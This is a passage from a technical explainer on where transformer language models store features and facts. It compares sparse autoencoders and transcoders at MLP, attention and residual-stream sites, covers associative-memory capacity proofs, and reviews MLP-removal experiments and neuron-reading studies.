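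One of the latents they studied most closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Fixing the latent at a high value made the model produce Arabic script after a list of numbers. No neuron responds in the same way, and the one whose activity correlates most closely with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

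To check whether such latents were typical, one of the researchers rated a random selection of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings covered the full range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. In another test, a language model used an explanation of each unit to predict which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

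These results are good evidence that the activations represent features that can't be seen in individual neurons. The study didn't compare the activations with the MLP output, so we can't conclude from it that the activations are a better place to attach the SAE. W_down in this model maps 512 activations to 128 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions the SAE had to reconstruct have no effect on the model's predictions.

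Two checks in the study apply to an SAE at any site. The first tests whether the latents reflect the model or only the text. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the latents still responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", so an easily described latent is weak evidence of a learned feature. The latents' effects on predictions are better evidence, because the SAE had no access to W_down or to the matrix that converts the stream into predictions.

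The second check measures how much of the MLP's effect on prediction loss the latents capture. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's improvement in loss. With 131,072 latents, this rose to 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues think these percentages are overestimates, because a model with its MLP removed is an especially poor baseline. They found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similar figures.

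The link from latents back to neurons is one of the main attractions of this site, but it has turned out to be of limited use. Neel Nanda independently repeated Bricken and colleagues' experiment on another one-layer model, and they published a summary of his results with their paper. About 4% of the latents corresponded closely to a single neuron, another 4% to between two and ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread over many. Knowing which neurons make up a typical latent therefore doesn't give a short explanation of how the MLP computes it.

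Anthropic's team next applied the method to the MLP activations of an 8-layer model. In an update in its online publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team reported more interpretable latents but no clear evidence that these were the model's "true features" or that the team had found them all.

### The argument for the residual stream

When Anthropic moved on to a full-scale commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues switched to training their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. They gave three reasons. The stream is narrower than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute. They expected the middle of the model to contain the most abstract features. They also wanted to reduce a problem they call *cross-layer superposition*.

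For Llama, an SAE on the MLP's hidden activations needs 3.5 times as many weights as one on the residual stream with the same number of latents. With the same expansion factor, it needs about 12 times as many, because the number of latents grows too. The MLP output is exactly as wide as the residual stream, so SAE size is no reason to prefer the stream to the output.

Cross-layer superposition is a reason to attach the autoencoder to the residual stream rather than to MLP outputs. Training optimizes a model's predictions and mostly doesn't constrain which layer computes what, so a single feature can be spread over several layers. Suppose four consecutive MLPs each write a quarter of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the same direction. SAEs trained on their outputs would at best find four separate latents in four dictionaries, with nothing to show that they belong together. The residual stream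 after the fourth MLP contains the sum of the four contributions, so an SAE trained there can represent the whole feature with one latent.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures of the bridge as well as to mentions of it. Other latents respond to the same concept in several languages, and others to security flaws in computer code. Changing the latents' values changed the model's behaviour in matching ways. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance.

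Attaching the SAE to the residual stream only partly solves the problem of features spread over layers. If a feature is spread over four MLPs and the last two come after the point where the SAE is attached, the SAE captures only half of the feature. Templeton and colleagues consider this difficulty fundamental. They would ideally have used transcoders on the MLPs, but thought these would be especially hard to reconcile with such features.

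The residual stream has a more serious drawback for studying whether MLPs store features. The Golden Gate Bridge latent shows that the model has a representation of the bridge by its middle layer, but not whether an MLP supplied that information, attention moved it from an earlier word, or much of it was already in the token vectors.

A researcher can recover some of this information afterwards. Before the nonlinearity, a latent's value is the dot product of its encoder vector w with the stream, plus a constant. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term per block:

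w · h = w · (token vector) + Σ w · (attention outputs) + Σ w · (MLP outputs)

If the MLP in layer 9 accounts for most of the total, its output provides most of what makes the latent fire. This suggests where to look, but it doesn't establish that the fact is stored in that MLP's weights, because the MLP may have been responding to something an earlier layer had already computed.

### Comparing reconstructions across sites

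Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope allows a direct comparison, because Lieberum and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on attention heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of two models. At a given L0, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was roughly the same at all three sites. Delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream, which means that errors there did more damage to the model's predictions.

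Lieberum and colleagues explain the higher delta loss of SAEs on the residual stream by the small size of a single MLP block's output relative to the stream. Suppose the MLP output has one hundredth of the stream's variance, and the SAE at each site misses 20% of its own vector's variance. The error in the MLP output is then 0.2% of the stream's variance, while the error in the stream is 20%. All the information that passes from earlier layers to later ones goes through the stream, so nothing can make up for the larger error. Delta loss would therefore be higher for the stream even if both SAEs had found equally good features.

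Expressing delta loss as a percentage of the loss increase from removing the vector doesn't solve the problem, and it can reverse the ranking. For example, if removing an MLP's output raises the loss by 0.05 and inserting its SAE raises it by 0.01, the SAE loses 20% of the MLP's contribution. If removing the residual stream raises the loss by 8 and inserting its SAE raises it by 0.1, that SAE loses only about 1%. The stream's SAE has ten times the delta loss but looks far better as a percentage. Neither measure is much evidence of which site has the better features.

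The two sites also differ in how much of the model they cover. An SAE on the stream after layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model (counting from layer 0) accounts for the token vector and the outputs of 42 blocks. Covering those outputs individually would take 42 SAEs, and inserting them all at once would let their errors build up. A low delta loss for an SAE on one MLP output reflects the effect of replacing only one of those 42 outputs.

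Delta loss is more informative when both methods replace the same vector, because the difference in size between the residual stream and a block's output can't affect the comparison. Lieberum and colleagues also trained transcoders on the smaller Gemma 2 model. Replacing the MLP output with the transcoders' reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing it with that of SAEs trained on the MLP output, at the same L0. A likely reason is that a transcoder's task is harder. The choice between them depends on whether a link to the MLP's input is worth a less accurate reconstruction.

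Comparing feature quality across sites would require testing the latents themselves, for example by scoring explanations of them or by changing matched latents and measuring the effects. McDougall and colleagues published interpretability scores with Gemma Scope 2, but these are for SAEs on the residual stream, so they don't show which site is best.

### Interpretable latents outside the MLP

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues thought the method might work on attention, but said that nobody had yet produced a clear example. Connor Kissane and colleagues provided one in 2024 by training SAEs on attention layer outputs and finding interpretable latents there too. They also released SAEs for every attention layer of GPT-2 small.

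Lieberum and colleagues adopted their choice of site, which differs slightly from the usual one for MLPs. The SAE takes the concatenated outputs of all the attention heads, before the output matrix combines them. This corresponds to reading an MLP's activations before W_down and has a similar benefit, because each head has its own section of the vector and a researcher can see which heads a latent depends on. In Llama, 32 heads with 128 dimensions each make a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same width as the residual stream. For the MLP, reading before the final matrix means using a much wider vector.

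SAEs find interpretable latents in attention outputs and in the residual stream, which counts against the claim that a model represents features only in its MLPs. But this evidence is limited, because attention copies information that is already in the stream. A latent for "Paris" in the output of layer 20's attention may represent something that an MLP in layer 10 wrote and attention then moved to another token. In that case, the MLP could still be where the model stores the fact.

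The first layer offers a cleaner test because its attention block runs before any MLP, so a feature in that block's output that combines information from several words can't have come from an MLP. Some latents in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model suggest that attention and MLP blocks can also contribute to the same prediction. For example, one latent predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", and the model uses its MLP for this even though attention could make the prediction alone.

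Other researchers have dealt with the choice of layer by training one dictionary for several layers. The simplest design is a single SAE trained on residual stream vectors from every layer. The same latent can then fire at different layers, and researchers don't have to match latents between separate dictionaries for each layer.

A *crosscoder* instead reconstructs several layers at once. In McDougall and colleagues' version, each latent reads from one layer and can write to the reconstruction of that layer and any later one in the set. Their crosscoders cover the residual stream at four depths. Training them from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the team tried starting from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. This produced many duplicates, because SAEs at different layers had latents for nearly the same concept. They fixed this by going through the layers in order and, for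 each latent they picked, excluding the most similar latent in each later layer.

These duplicates are further evidence that a feature doesn't belong to one layer, but they don't show that several layers compute it. The stream carries forward whatever a block has written, so one MLP could write a feature once and SAEs at every later layer would find it. Duplicates among the SAEs on individual MLP outputs would be stronger evidence, because each MLP would have to write the feature itself.

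### Current practice

The large public suites are no longer limited to a single site. The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B from He et al. cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, along with transcoders. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, does the same for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall et al. report that producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data.

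Researchers have put more effort into the residual stream than into the other sites, though. In the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with about a million latents only on the stream. It was also the only site they covered in the 27-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model. Gemma Scope 2 covers the other sites in every model size and in the instruction-tuned models, but its million-latent SAEs are still only for the stream. The guide on the download page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* assumes that most users will start with the stream. It recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

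McDougall and colleagues consider transcoders particularly useful for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer linear, and so much easier to separate from everything else. They trained transcoders for every layer, both with and without the linear skip path. For two of the smaller models, they also trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. SAEs on the MLP output are therefore more specific than those on the residual stream but less informative about the computation than transcoders.

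"The MLP output" needs a more exact definition in these models. Llama normalises the vector that goes into the MLP and adds the result of W_down directly to the stream. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise a second time on the way out:

h″ = h′ + Norm_out(MLP(Norm_in(h′)))

Both Gemma suites attach the SAE after Norm_out, so its input is exactly the vector the layer adds to the stream. This follows the argument that an SAE should reconstruct only what the rest of the model receives. If every neuron's activation doubled, the output of W_down would double too, but Norm_out would scale it back and the stream would receive almost exactly the same vector. An SAE attached before Norm_out would have to reconstruct differences in size that do not reach later layers.

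The second normalisation also complicates comparisons between latents and neurons. The output is still a sum over neurons, but how much each neuron adds depends on the activations of all the others. Before comparing a neuron's value vector with an SAE's decoder column, a researcher has to apply Norm_out's learned factors to the value vector.

Transcoders read from the other end of the block, just after Norm_in. For the transcoders in the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues moved Norm_in's learned factors into the MLP's weight matrices before collecting data. This changes the vector that the transcoder reads, but not what the model computes. Inputs from an unmodified copy of Gemma 2 are therefore on the wrong scale for these transcoders, so the team published code that makes the same adjustment.

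More recent transcoders, such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, still read the MLP's input after normalisation. To test what a latent does, the study changes the latent activations from z to z′ and adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the real MLP output. Adding only the difference preserves the part of the output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct, so any change in the model's behaviour comes from the altered latents.

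## What theory and controlled training show about where knowledge can be held

The choice of site affects which features a researcher can read from a model's activity. Whether the MLP's weights hold facts is a separate question that researchers can study without an autoencoder. Some prove how many facts a block of a given size could hold. Others train small models from scratch with one block shrunk, removed or frozen, and measure how much the models still learn.

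### A weight matrix as a memory

An *associative memory* returns a stored item when it receives the matching cue. A single weight matrix can do this, in a design that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. Each fact has a key vector k for the cue and a value vector u for the answer, and the matrix is the sum of their products:

W = u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ + … + uₙkₙᵀ

Each term is an *outer product*, a full matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number in u times the c-th number in k. Multiplying W by a query q gives

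Wq = (k₁·q)u₁ + (k₂·q)u₂ + … + (kₙ·q)uₙ

so each value comes back in proportion to how well its key matches the query. The model then picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result, which is also how a language model scores possible next tokens.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions. France has the key (1, 0) and Paris the value (0, 1), while Japan has the key (0, 1) and Tokyo the value (1, 0). W then has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying it by France's key returns exactly the value for Paris because the two keys are at right angles.

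Two dimensions have no room for a third key at right angles to both. If Egypt has the key (0.6, 0.8) and Cairo the value (0.8, 0.6), adding this fact changes the rows of W to (0.48, 1.64) and (1.36, 0.48). The scores are now:

| Query | Paris | Tokyo | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.36 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| Japan | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| Egypt | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Japan plus a tenth of France | 0.62 | 1.69 | 1.72 |

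The matrix still gets all three facts right, but Tokyo scores only 0.04 higher than Cairo, because Egypt's key overlaps with Japan's and Cairo's value overlaps with Tokyo's. In the last row, a slightly contaminated query changes the answer to Cairo.

### How many facts fit

If all keys had to be at right angles to each other, a d × d matrix could hold only d facts. Allowing some overlap raises the limit considerably. Random unit vectors in d dimensions have dot products of around 1/√d, so each stored fact typically changes the score of a wrong answer by about 1/d. With n facts and random signs, these changes add up to about √n/d. The highest of n such scores is larger by a factor of about √(2 ln n), while the right answer scores about 1. The right answer therefore no longer scores highest when √(2n ln n)/d reaches 1, or d² = 2n ln n.

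Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that this rough estimate gives the exact threshold as the sizes grow. A matrix that recalls every fact exists if there are more weights than this, but not if there are fewer. They also prove that the plain sum of outer products works with about four times as many weights. Their more efficient version sets aside a few dimensions to correct the facts that the sum gets wrong. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reaches the same threshold through a simplified version of the problem and extends the calculation to two-layer linear networks.

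For a matrix as wide as Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream (d = 4,096), the formula gives a capacity of about 630,000 facts, or one for every 27 weights. If the keys had to be at right angles, the capacity would be 4,096. Picking one answer out of 630,000 takes about 19 bits, so the matrix would store roughly 0.7 bits per weight.

The proof assumes random vectors and a different answer for each key. Embeddings in real models tend to cluster, which increases interference. Shared answers can be a bigger problem. If thousands of towns have the answer "France", their keys add up in the matrix, and "France" can get a high score for unrelated queries. In the worst case, capacity falls back to around d.

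A layer in a deep network may not need perfect recall. Barnfield and colleagues show that when the number of facts is proportional to d², without the logarithm, no matrix recalls them all correctly. The right answer can still rank above most other candidates, which could be enough if later layers narrow the candidates further.

### What the MLP's hidden layer adds

A matrix that maps the d-dimensional residual stream to itself has a fixed size, whereas an MLP can have any number of hidden neurons. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that an MLP with m neurons can store a number of facts proportional to m × d, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the neurons have random input weights, and the output weights link each fact's value to the pattern of activity its key produces across all the neurons.

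The nonlinearity reduces interference. In effect, the MLP weights each value by a power of the match between key and query, such as (k·q)³, instead of the match itself. Cubing leaves a perfect match at 1 but reduces the overlap of 0.8 between Japan and Egypt to 0.51. It also corrects the result for the contaminated query in the example above, where Tokyo now scores 1.51 and Cairo 1.44.

No neuron in this construction is dedicated to a single fact. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, build an MLP that is much easier to interpret, with one neuron for each vocabulary token. The neuron's key vector is the token's embedding, and its value vector encodes how likely each possible next token is. This is the key-value memory of Geva and colleagues in its simplest form, but it can hold only as many keys as it has neurons. At Llama's width, each key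 would take 8,192 weights in a plain MLP. A model that stores many more facts than it has neurons has to spread them across neurons, so efficient storage is one reason to expect neurons to be hard to interpret.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, apply the same approach to gated MLPs like Llama's. They leave out the SiLU function, which gives

MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ (Gx))

A and G are random, and B is a sum of outer products between each fact's value and the hidden activity its key produces. The match between key and query is then approximately squared. For F facts with random keys and values, they prove that the right answer beats every wrong one by a margin of at least

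1 − C√(F ln F / (m d))

where C is a constant. Keeping this positive takes a number of weights proportional to F ln F. No design can improve on that by more than a constant factor if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because choosing among F answers F times takes F log₂ F bits. For clustered embeddings, the bound includes penalties for overlapping keys, overlapping values, and cases where both overlap for the same facts.

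The margin matters because an MLP in a transformer gets its queries from attention, which rarely produces a clean key. Garcia and colleagues gave a transformer an MLP that already stored every fact and hid the key among junk tokens. The transformer still made mistakes when the margin was barely above zero, which shows that a model can fail to recall a fact its MLP stores. It became reliable only when the margin was larger.

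They also trained a one-layer transformer to name who wrote each book, using a frozen MLP that stored the answers. They then replaced the MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were different. The model gave the new answers with almost perfect accuracy, and its perplexity on other text rose by only 2%. This shows that a transformer can keep a replaceable store of facts in its MLP. But the researchers put the facts there before training the rest of the model, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a store.

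The constructions also don't show how a trained MLP arranges its facts. The best of Garcia and colleagues' formulas needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained by gradient descent on the same facts, so training evidently finds a more compact arrangement than any of these formulas.

### Attention can hold the same facts

Nichani and colleagues also compare the two blocks directly. In their task, a one-layer transformer is given a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital", at random positions among meaningless tokens, and has to give the answer. They prove that either block can store the S × R facts formed by S subjects and R relations.

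In the MLP version, attention finds the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors. The MLP then maps the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital" to "Paris". This requires m × d to be at least about S × R.

In the attention-only version, some heads respond to the subject and write a sum of everything associated with it, such as "Paris" and "euro". Other heads respond to the relation and write a sum of all the capitals. "Paris" scores 2 because it appears in both sums, while "euro" and "Tokyo" each appear in only one and score 1. The facts are stored in the value and output matrices, which determine what a head writes about the tokens it attends to. The number of attention weights needed is also roughly proportional to the number of facts, provided that no relation has more possible answers than there are relations.

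Both proofs assume random embeddings, one right answer per question, and no answer shared between relations. The attention-only proof depends on the last assumption. If someone was born in Boston and works in Chicago, both cities are associated with that person and both are possible answers to "birth city", so the attention-only model gives them the same score. An MLP avoids this problem because it looks up the person and the relation as a pair. Deeper attention-only models may avoid it in other ways.

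Both versions also need enough attention to pick out the subject and relation from the other tokens. Above that minimum, Nichani and colleagues could trade attention weights for MLP weights, or the reverse, and keep accuracy near 100% on a set of 1,024 facts. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights, which suggests that the models used both blocks.

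Results on which block is more efficient depend on the setup. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) makes different assumptions about the data and guarantees much less for a single attention layer. With H heads, each with queries and keys of dimension d_h, the layer can memorise on the order of H × d_h examples if the context is at least d_h tokens long. That is thousands of examples for 32 heads of 128 dimensions, though this is a lower bound and the layer may be able to store more. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compared one-layer models with equal numbers of parameters. Accuracy grew linearly with size in the attention-only models, but not in those with an MLP and a single head.

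Two models could store the same facts in different blocks and answer every question identically, so correct answers don't reveal where the facts are. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large models use memories of this kind, and whether researchers could find out which block holds a particular fact.

### Training with smaller MLPs or none

Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to measure how much knowledge models store through ordinary training. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. These details and the person's pronoun contain about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. The training sets covered between 10,000 and 20 million people, and the main models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. They calculated how many bits a model had learned by using its prediction loss on the tokens that state the facts,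 so a partly learned fact counts in part.

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact, usually in new wording. The number of exposures turned out to determine whether the MLPs mattered:

| GPT-2 variant | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Full MLPs | About 2 | About 1 |
| MLPs a quarter of the size | About 2 | About 1 |
| No MLPs | About 2 | Lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |

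The 1,000-exposure results show that, given enough training, attention weights can hold as much knowledge per weight as MLP weights. But removing GPT-2's MLPs leaves its layers with about a third as many weights, so those layers can hold about a third as much knowledge in total.

With 100 exposures to each fact, models with MLPs stored more per parameter than models without them, so MLPs seem to help a model learn facts faster. This result may be more relevant to rare facts, which appear only a few times even in a very large collection of text. Also at 100 exposures, Llama-style models stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and replacing their gated MLPs with standard ones noticeably improved the larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to gated MLPs being harder to train.

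They also tested mixture-of-experts models, with 32 small experts in place of each MLP. Capacity per parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 at 100, even though the model used just 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Experts inactive on a given token evidently still hold knowledge.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on synthetic sequences and found a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so the figure of two bits is not universal. The comparison between architectures is more informative than the absolute figure because it uses the same data and counting method.

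The attention-only models of Ndubuaku and colleagues, trained on a synthetic corpus rich in step-by-step reasoning, also nearly caught up with standard transformers after longer training. At equal parameter counts, their prediction loss was higher by 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens, 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion. But the attention-only model had 20 layers, compared with 4 in the standard one, and took about twice as much computation per token. When Ndubuaku and colleagues matched the computation instead, the standard transformer had 1.8 times as many parameters and its loss was 0.26 nats lower. MLPs therefore add capacity with less computation, even if a weight in either block can hold about as much.

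Ndubuaku and colleagues also looked at which weights took over the MLPs' role. In ordinary transformers, the matrices that carry content use a growing number of independent directions during training. In the attention-only models, this growth moved to attention's output matrix, the only one through which those models can write to the residual stream. They interpret this as storage having moved, but the evidence is indirect because they did not trace individual facts.

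They first expected the attention-only models to do worst on exercises that test memorisation. This was wrong, and after the longest training these models were slightly ahead. They then proposed that the models fall behind when the context gives few clues. From this, they predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats for models trained on educational web text instead, and measured 0.040. This supports the revised explanation, but only for small models.

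*MemoryLLM* keeps the MLPs but separates them from attention. Each MLP reads only the token's original embedding, which makes it a lookup table for individual tokens. Such an MLP could store what usually goes with "France", but it couldn't look up "France" and "capital" as a pair, because it never receives the two together. Ordinary MLPs can look up the pair because attention has already combined information from both tokens.

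### Freezing blocks instead of removing them

Removing a block changes the model's size. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (earlier titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*), Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) instead kept every block and froze some weights at their random initial values.

The memorisation test used 262,144 random key-value pairs. Each value was one of 512 numbers, so a pair contained 9 bits. A second test measured retrieval from context. The prompt listed up to 30 pairs, and the model had to give the value paired with one of the keys.

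| Version | Trainable weights in the memorisation test | Pairs memorised | Bits per trainable weight | Retrieval from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| MLPs frozen | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| Random attention pattern, the same for every input | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

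The second and fourth rows show that memorising and retrieving depend mainly on different parts of the model. With its MLPs frozen, the model retrieved perfectly from the prompt but memorised few pairs. With a fixed attention pattern, it memorised most pairs but mostly failed to retrieve. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the memorising but work together with attention.

Freezing the MLPs in Dong and colleagues' models reduced storage per trainable weight by more than 60%, whereas removing them from Allen-Zhu and Li's well-trained models made no difference. The experiments aren't equivalent, because a frozen MLP still adds the output of its random weights to the residual stream, and the rest of the network has to compensate for it. Dong and colleagues' models were also smaller and trained on a different task.

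The loss from freezing a block is also a poor measure of how much that block would have stored. Freezing the query and key matrices fixed only 66,048 weights, but the model memorised 31% fewer pairs. That is a loss of about 730,000 bits, or 11 per frozen weight, whereas the fully trained model stored an average of only 3 bits per weight. The same calculation for the MLPs gives 4.8 bits per frozen weight. Much of this loss probably came from trainable weights that had become less useful. For example, an MLP can't store a fact efficiently if attention doesn't give it a distinct query.

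Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer from fully trained models that were close to their maximum capacity. If each of the L layers held an equal and independent share of the knowledge, this would have destroyed 1/L of it, but the loss could be much greater. They compare the model to a safe with a combination lock, in that recalling a fact depends on several layers at once.

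## Reading MLP neurons directly

Capacity proofs and small training experiments show how much an MLP could store. The most direct way to find out which features a trained MLP contains is to read its neurons one at a time. Each neuron's key and value vectors are already part of the model, so this doesn't require training a second network. Researchers were reading neurons this way about three years before Bricken and colleagues published their SAEs, and it remains the obvious baseline for judging SAEs.

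### What makes a neuron fire

The key-value account of the MLP comes from experiments that Geva and colleagues ran in 2020 on a 16-layer model with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 10 neurons from each layer. For each neuron, they recorded the activation after each word of every training sentence and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

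The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards, where one neuron responded to text about television shows, whatever the last word was. This is consistent with a separate test on 1,600 neurons, in which deleting the last word of a sentence beginning changed the activation more than deleting the first, but had less effect in the upper layers.

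Finding a pattern for every neuron is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar texts produce similar vectors. The 25 inputs that lie furthest along any direction will tend to resemble each other, even if the model doesn't use that direction. Geva and colleagues reasoned that three out of 25 randomly drawn sentences would rarely share a pattern, but the top inputs for random directions would have been a better comparison.

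### What a neuron writes

Geva and colleagues read a value vector by multiplying it by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score possible next words. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score. If a neuron stores a rule about what follows a pattern, its highest-scoring word should be the one that comes right after the text that activates the neuron most.

This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11 and reached 3.5% of neurons, nearly 9,000 times the rate expected by chance with a vocabulary of about 270,000 words. Of the 100 value vectors that most strongly favoured a single word, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 matched the next word in at least one of their neuron's 50 strongest examples. One vector that favoured "part" matched the next word in 92% of its neuron's 50 strongest examples, including one that ended with "owing in large".

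Neurons in the lower layers may still store information despite the low agreement. Geva and colleagues suggest that these layers may represent words in different directions from the final layer, in which case the final matrix is the wrong tool for reading them. The neurons could also be writing information for later layers to use, such as the grammatical role of a word, which the test would miss because it only measures next-word predictions.

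Even in the upper layers, one neuron rarely determines the MLP's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so the output usually combines hundreds of contributions rather than coming from a single stored item. In at least 68% of cases, the highest-scoring word for the whole MLP output differed from the highest-scoring word for every neuron. When at least one neuron had the same highest-scoring word as the output, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of".

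In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) then tested whether value vectors promote groups of related words instead of one particular word. Annotators read the 30 highest-scoring words for each of 10 value vectors per layer, in the same Wikipedia model and in GPT-2, and marked any pattern that at least four words shared. This time the researchers also compared the value vectors with random vectors that had the same mean and spread. The table gives the share of top words that fitted a concept, excluding patterns made up only of very common words or punctuation.

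| Vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

On average, value vectors scored more than twice as high as random ones. In every layer, including the lower ones where the 2020 test had found almost nothing, at least 40% of the top words in the Wikipedia model and at least 20% in GPT-2 fitted a concept. For example, one GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". But the annotators could not match nearly two thirds of GPT-2's top words to any concept.

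The last row gives one of the better arguments for decomposing the MLP output before trying to read it. By this measure, the whole output is no more readable than a random vector, even though many of the vectors that make it up are readable. The argument applies equally whether the output is decomposed into neurons or SAE latents.

The 2022 study also tested whether value vectors have the effects that their top words suggest. If later layers leave a neuron's contribution unchanged, the neuron multiplies each word's probability by e^(a·s), where a is the neuron's activation and s is its score for the word. The model then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With an activation of 3 and a score of 0.5, the factor before rescaling is about 4.5.

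Geva and colleagues picked 10 value vectors that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the activations of the corresponding neurons at 3 while GPT-2 generated text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Blocking a list of banned words reduced the share only to 46.9%. The effect depended heavily on the choice of neurons, since 10 vectors picked by an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7%.

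### Neurons with several meanings

The same annotations are also evidence that single neurons are awkward units of analysis. The students in the 2020 study found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, whereas a monosemantic neuron should have one.

This average can overstate the problem, because a neuron's patterns are sometimes related. Of the 25 strongest inputs for one neuron in layer 5, 21 end in the word "press". They include players pressing buttons, press conferences and a wrestling move called the gorilla press. The annotators also recorded a second pattern, news and the media, which overlaps with the first. The neuron seems to detect the word regardless of its meaning, and the average of 3.6 patterns per neuron could reflect many neurons like this one.

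However, the 25 inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny sample from the top of its range, and the neuron may respond to different things at lower strengths. In Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings, which covered the whole range, SAE latents scored much higher than neurons. Most researchers moved from neurons to learned latents because of results like this.

### Scoring neurons and latents on the same tests

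Ye and colleagues checked in 2025 whether that advantage holds in larger models. They treated each neuron as an SAE latent, with its value vector as the decoder column, and scored neurons and SAEs on SAEBench, a public collection of tests for SAEs. They did this at every layer of GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. All the SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, and those for the Gemma and Llama models came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

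They also scored a sparse version of the MLP that keeps only the 10 most active neurons for each token. As a baseline, they scored the neurons of a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. The results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B were:

| Test | SAE | All neurons | 10 most active neurons | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
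| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |

**Explained variance** measures how much of the MLP output the units reconstruct. All the neurons together score 1 by definition, even in a random transformer, because their sum is the output. It is more useful to compare the two sparse descriptions. The SAE captures 70% of the variance with about 100 active latents per token, while the 10 most active neurons capture 16%, but the SAE uses about ten times as many units.

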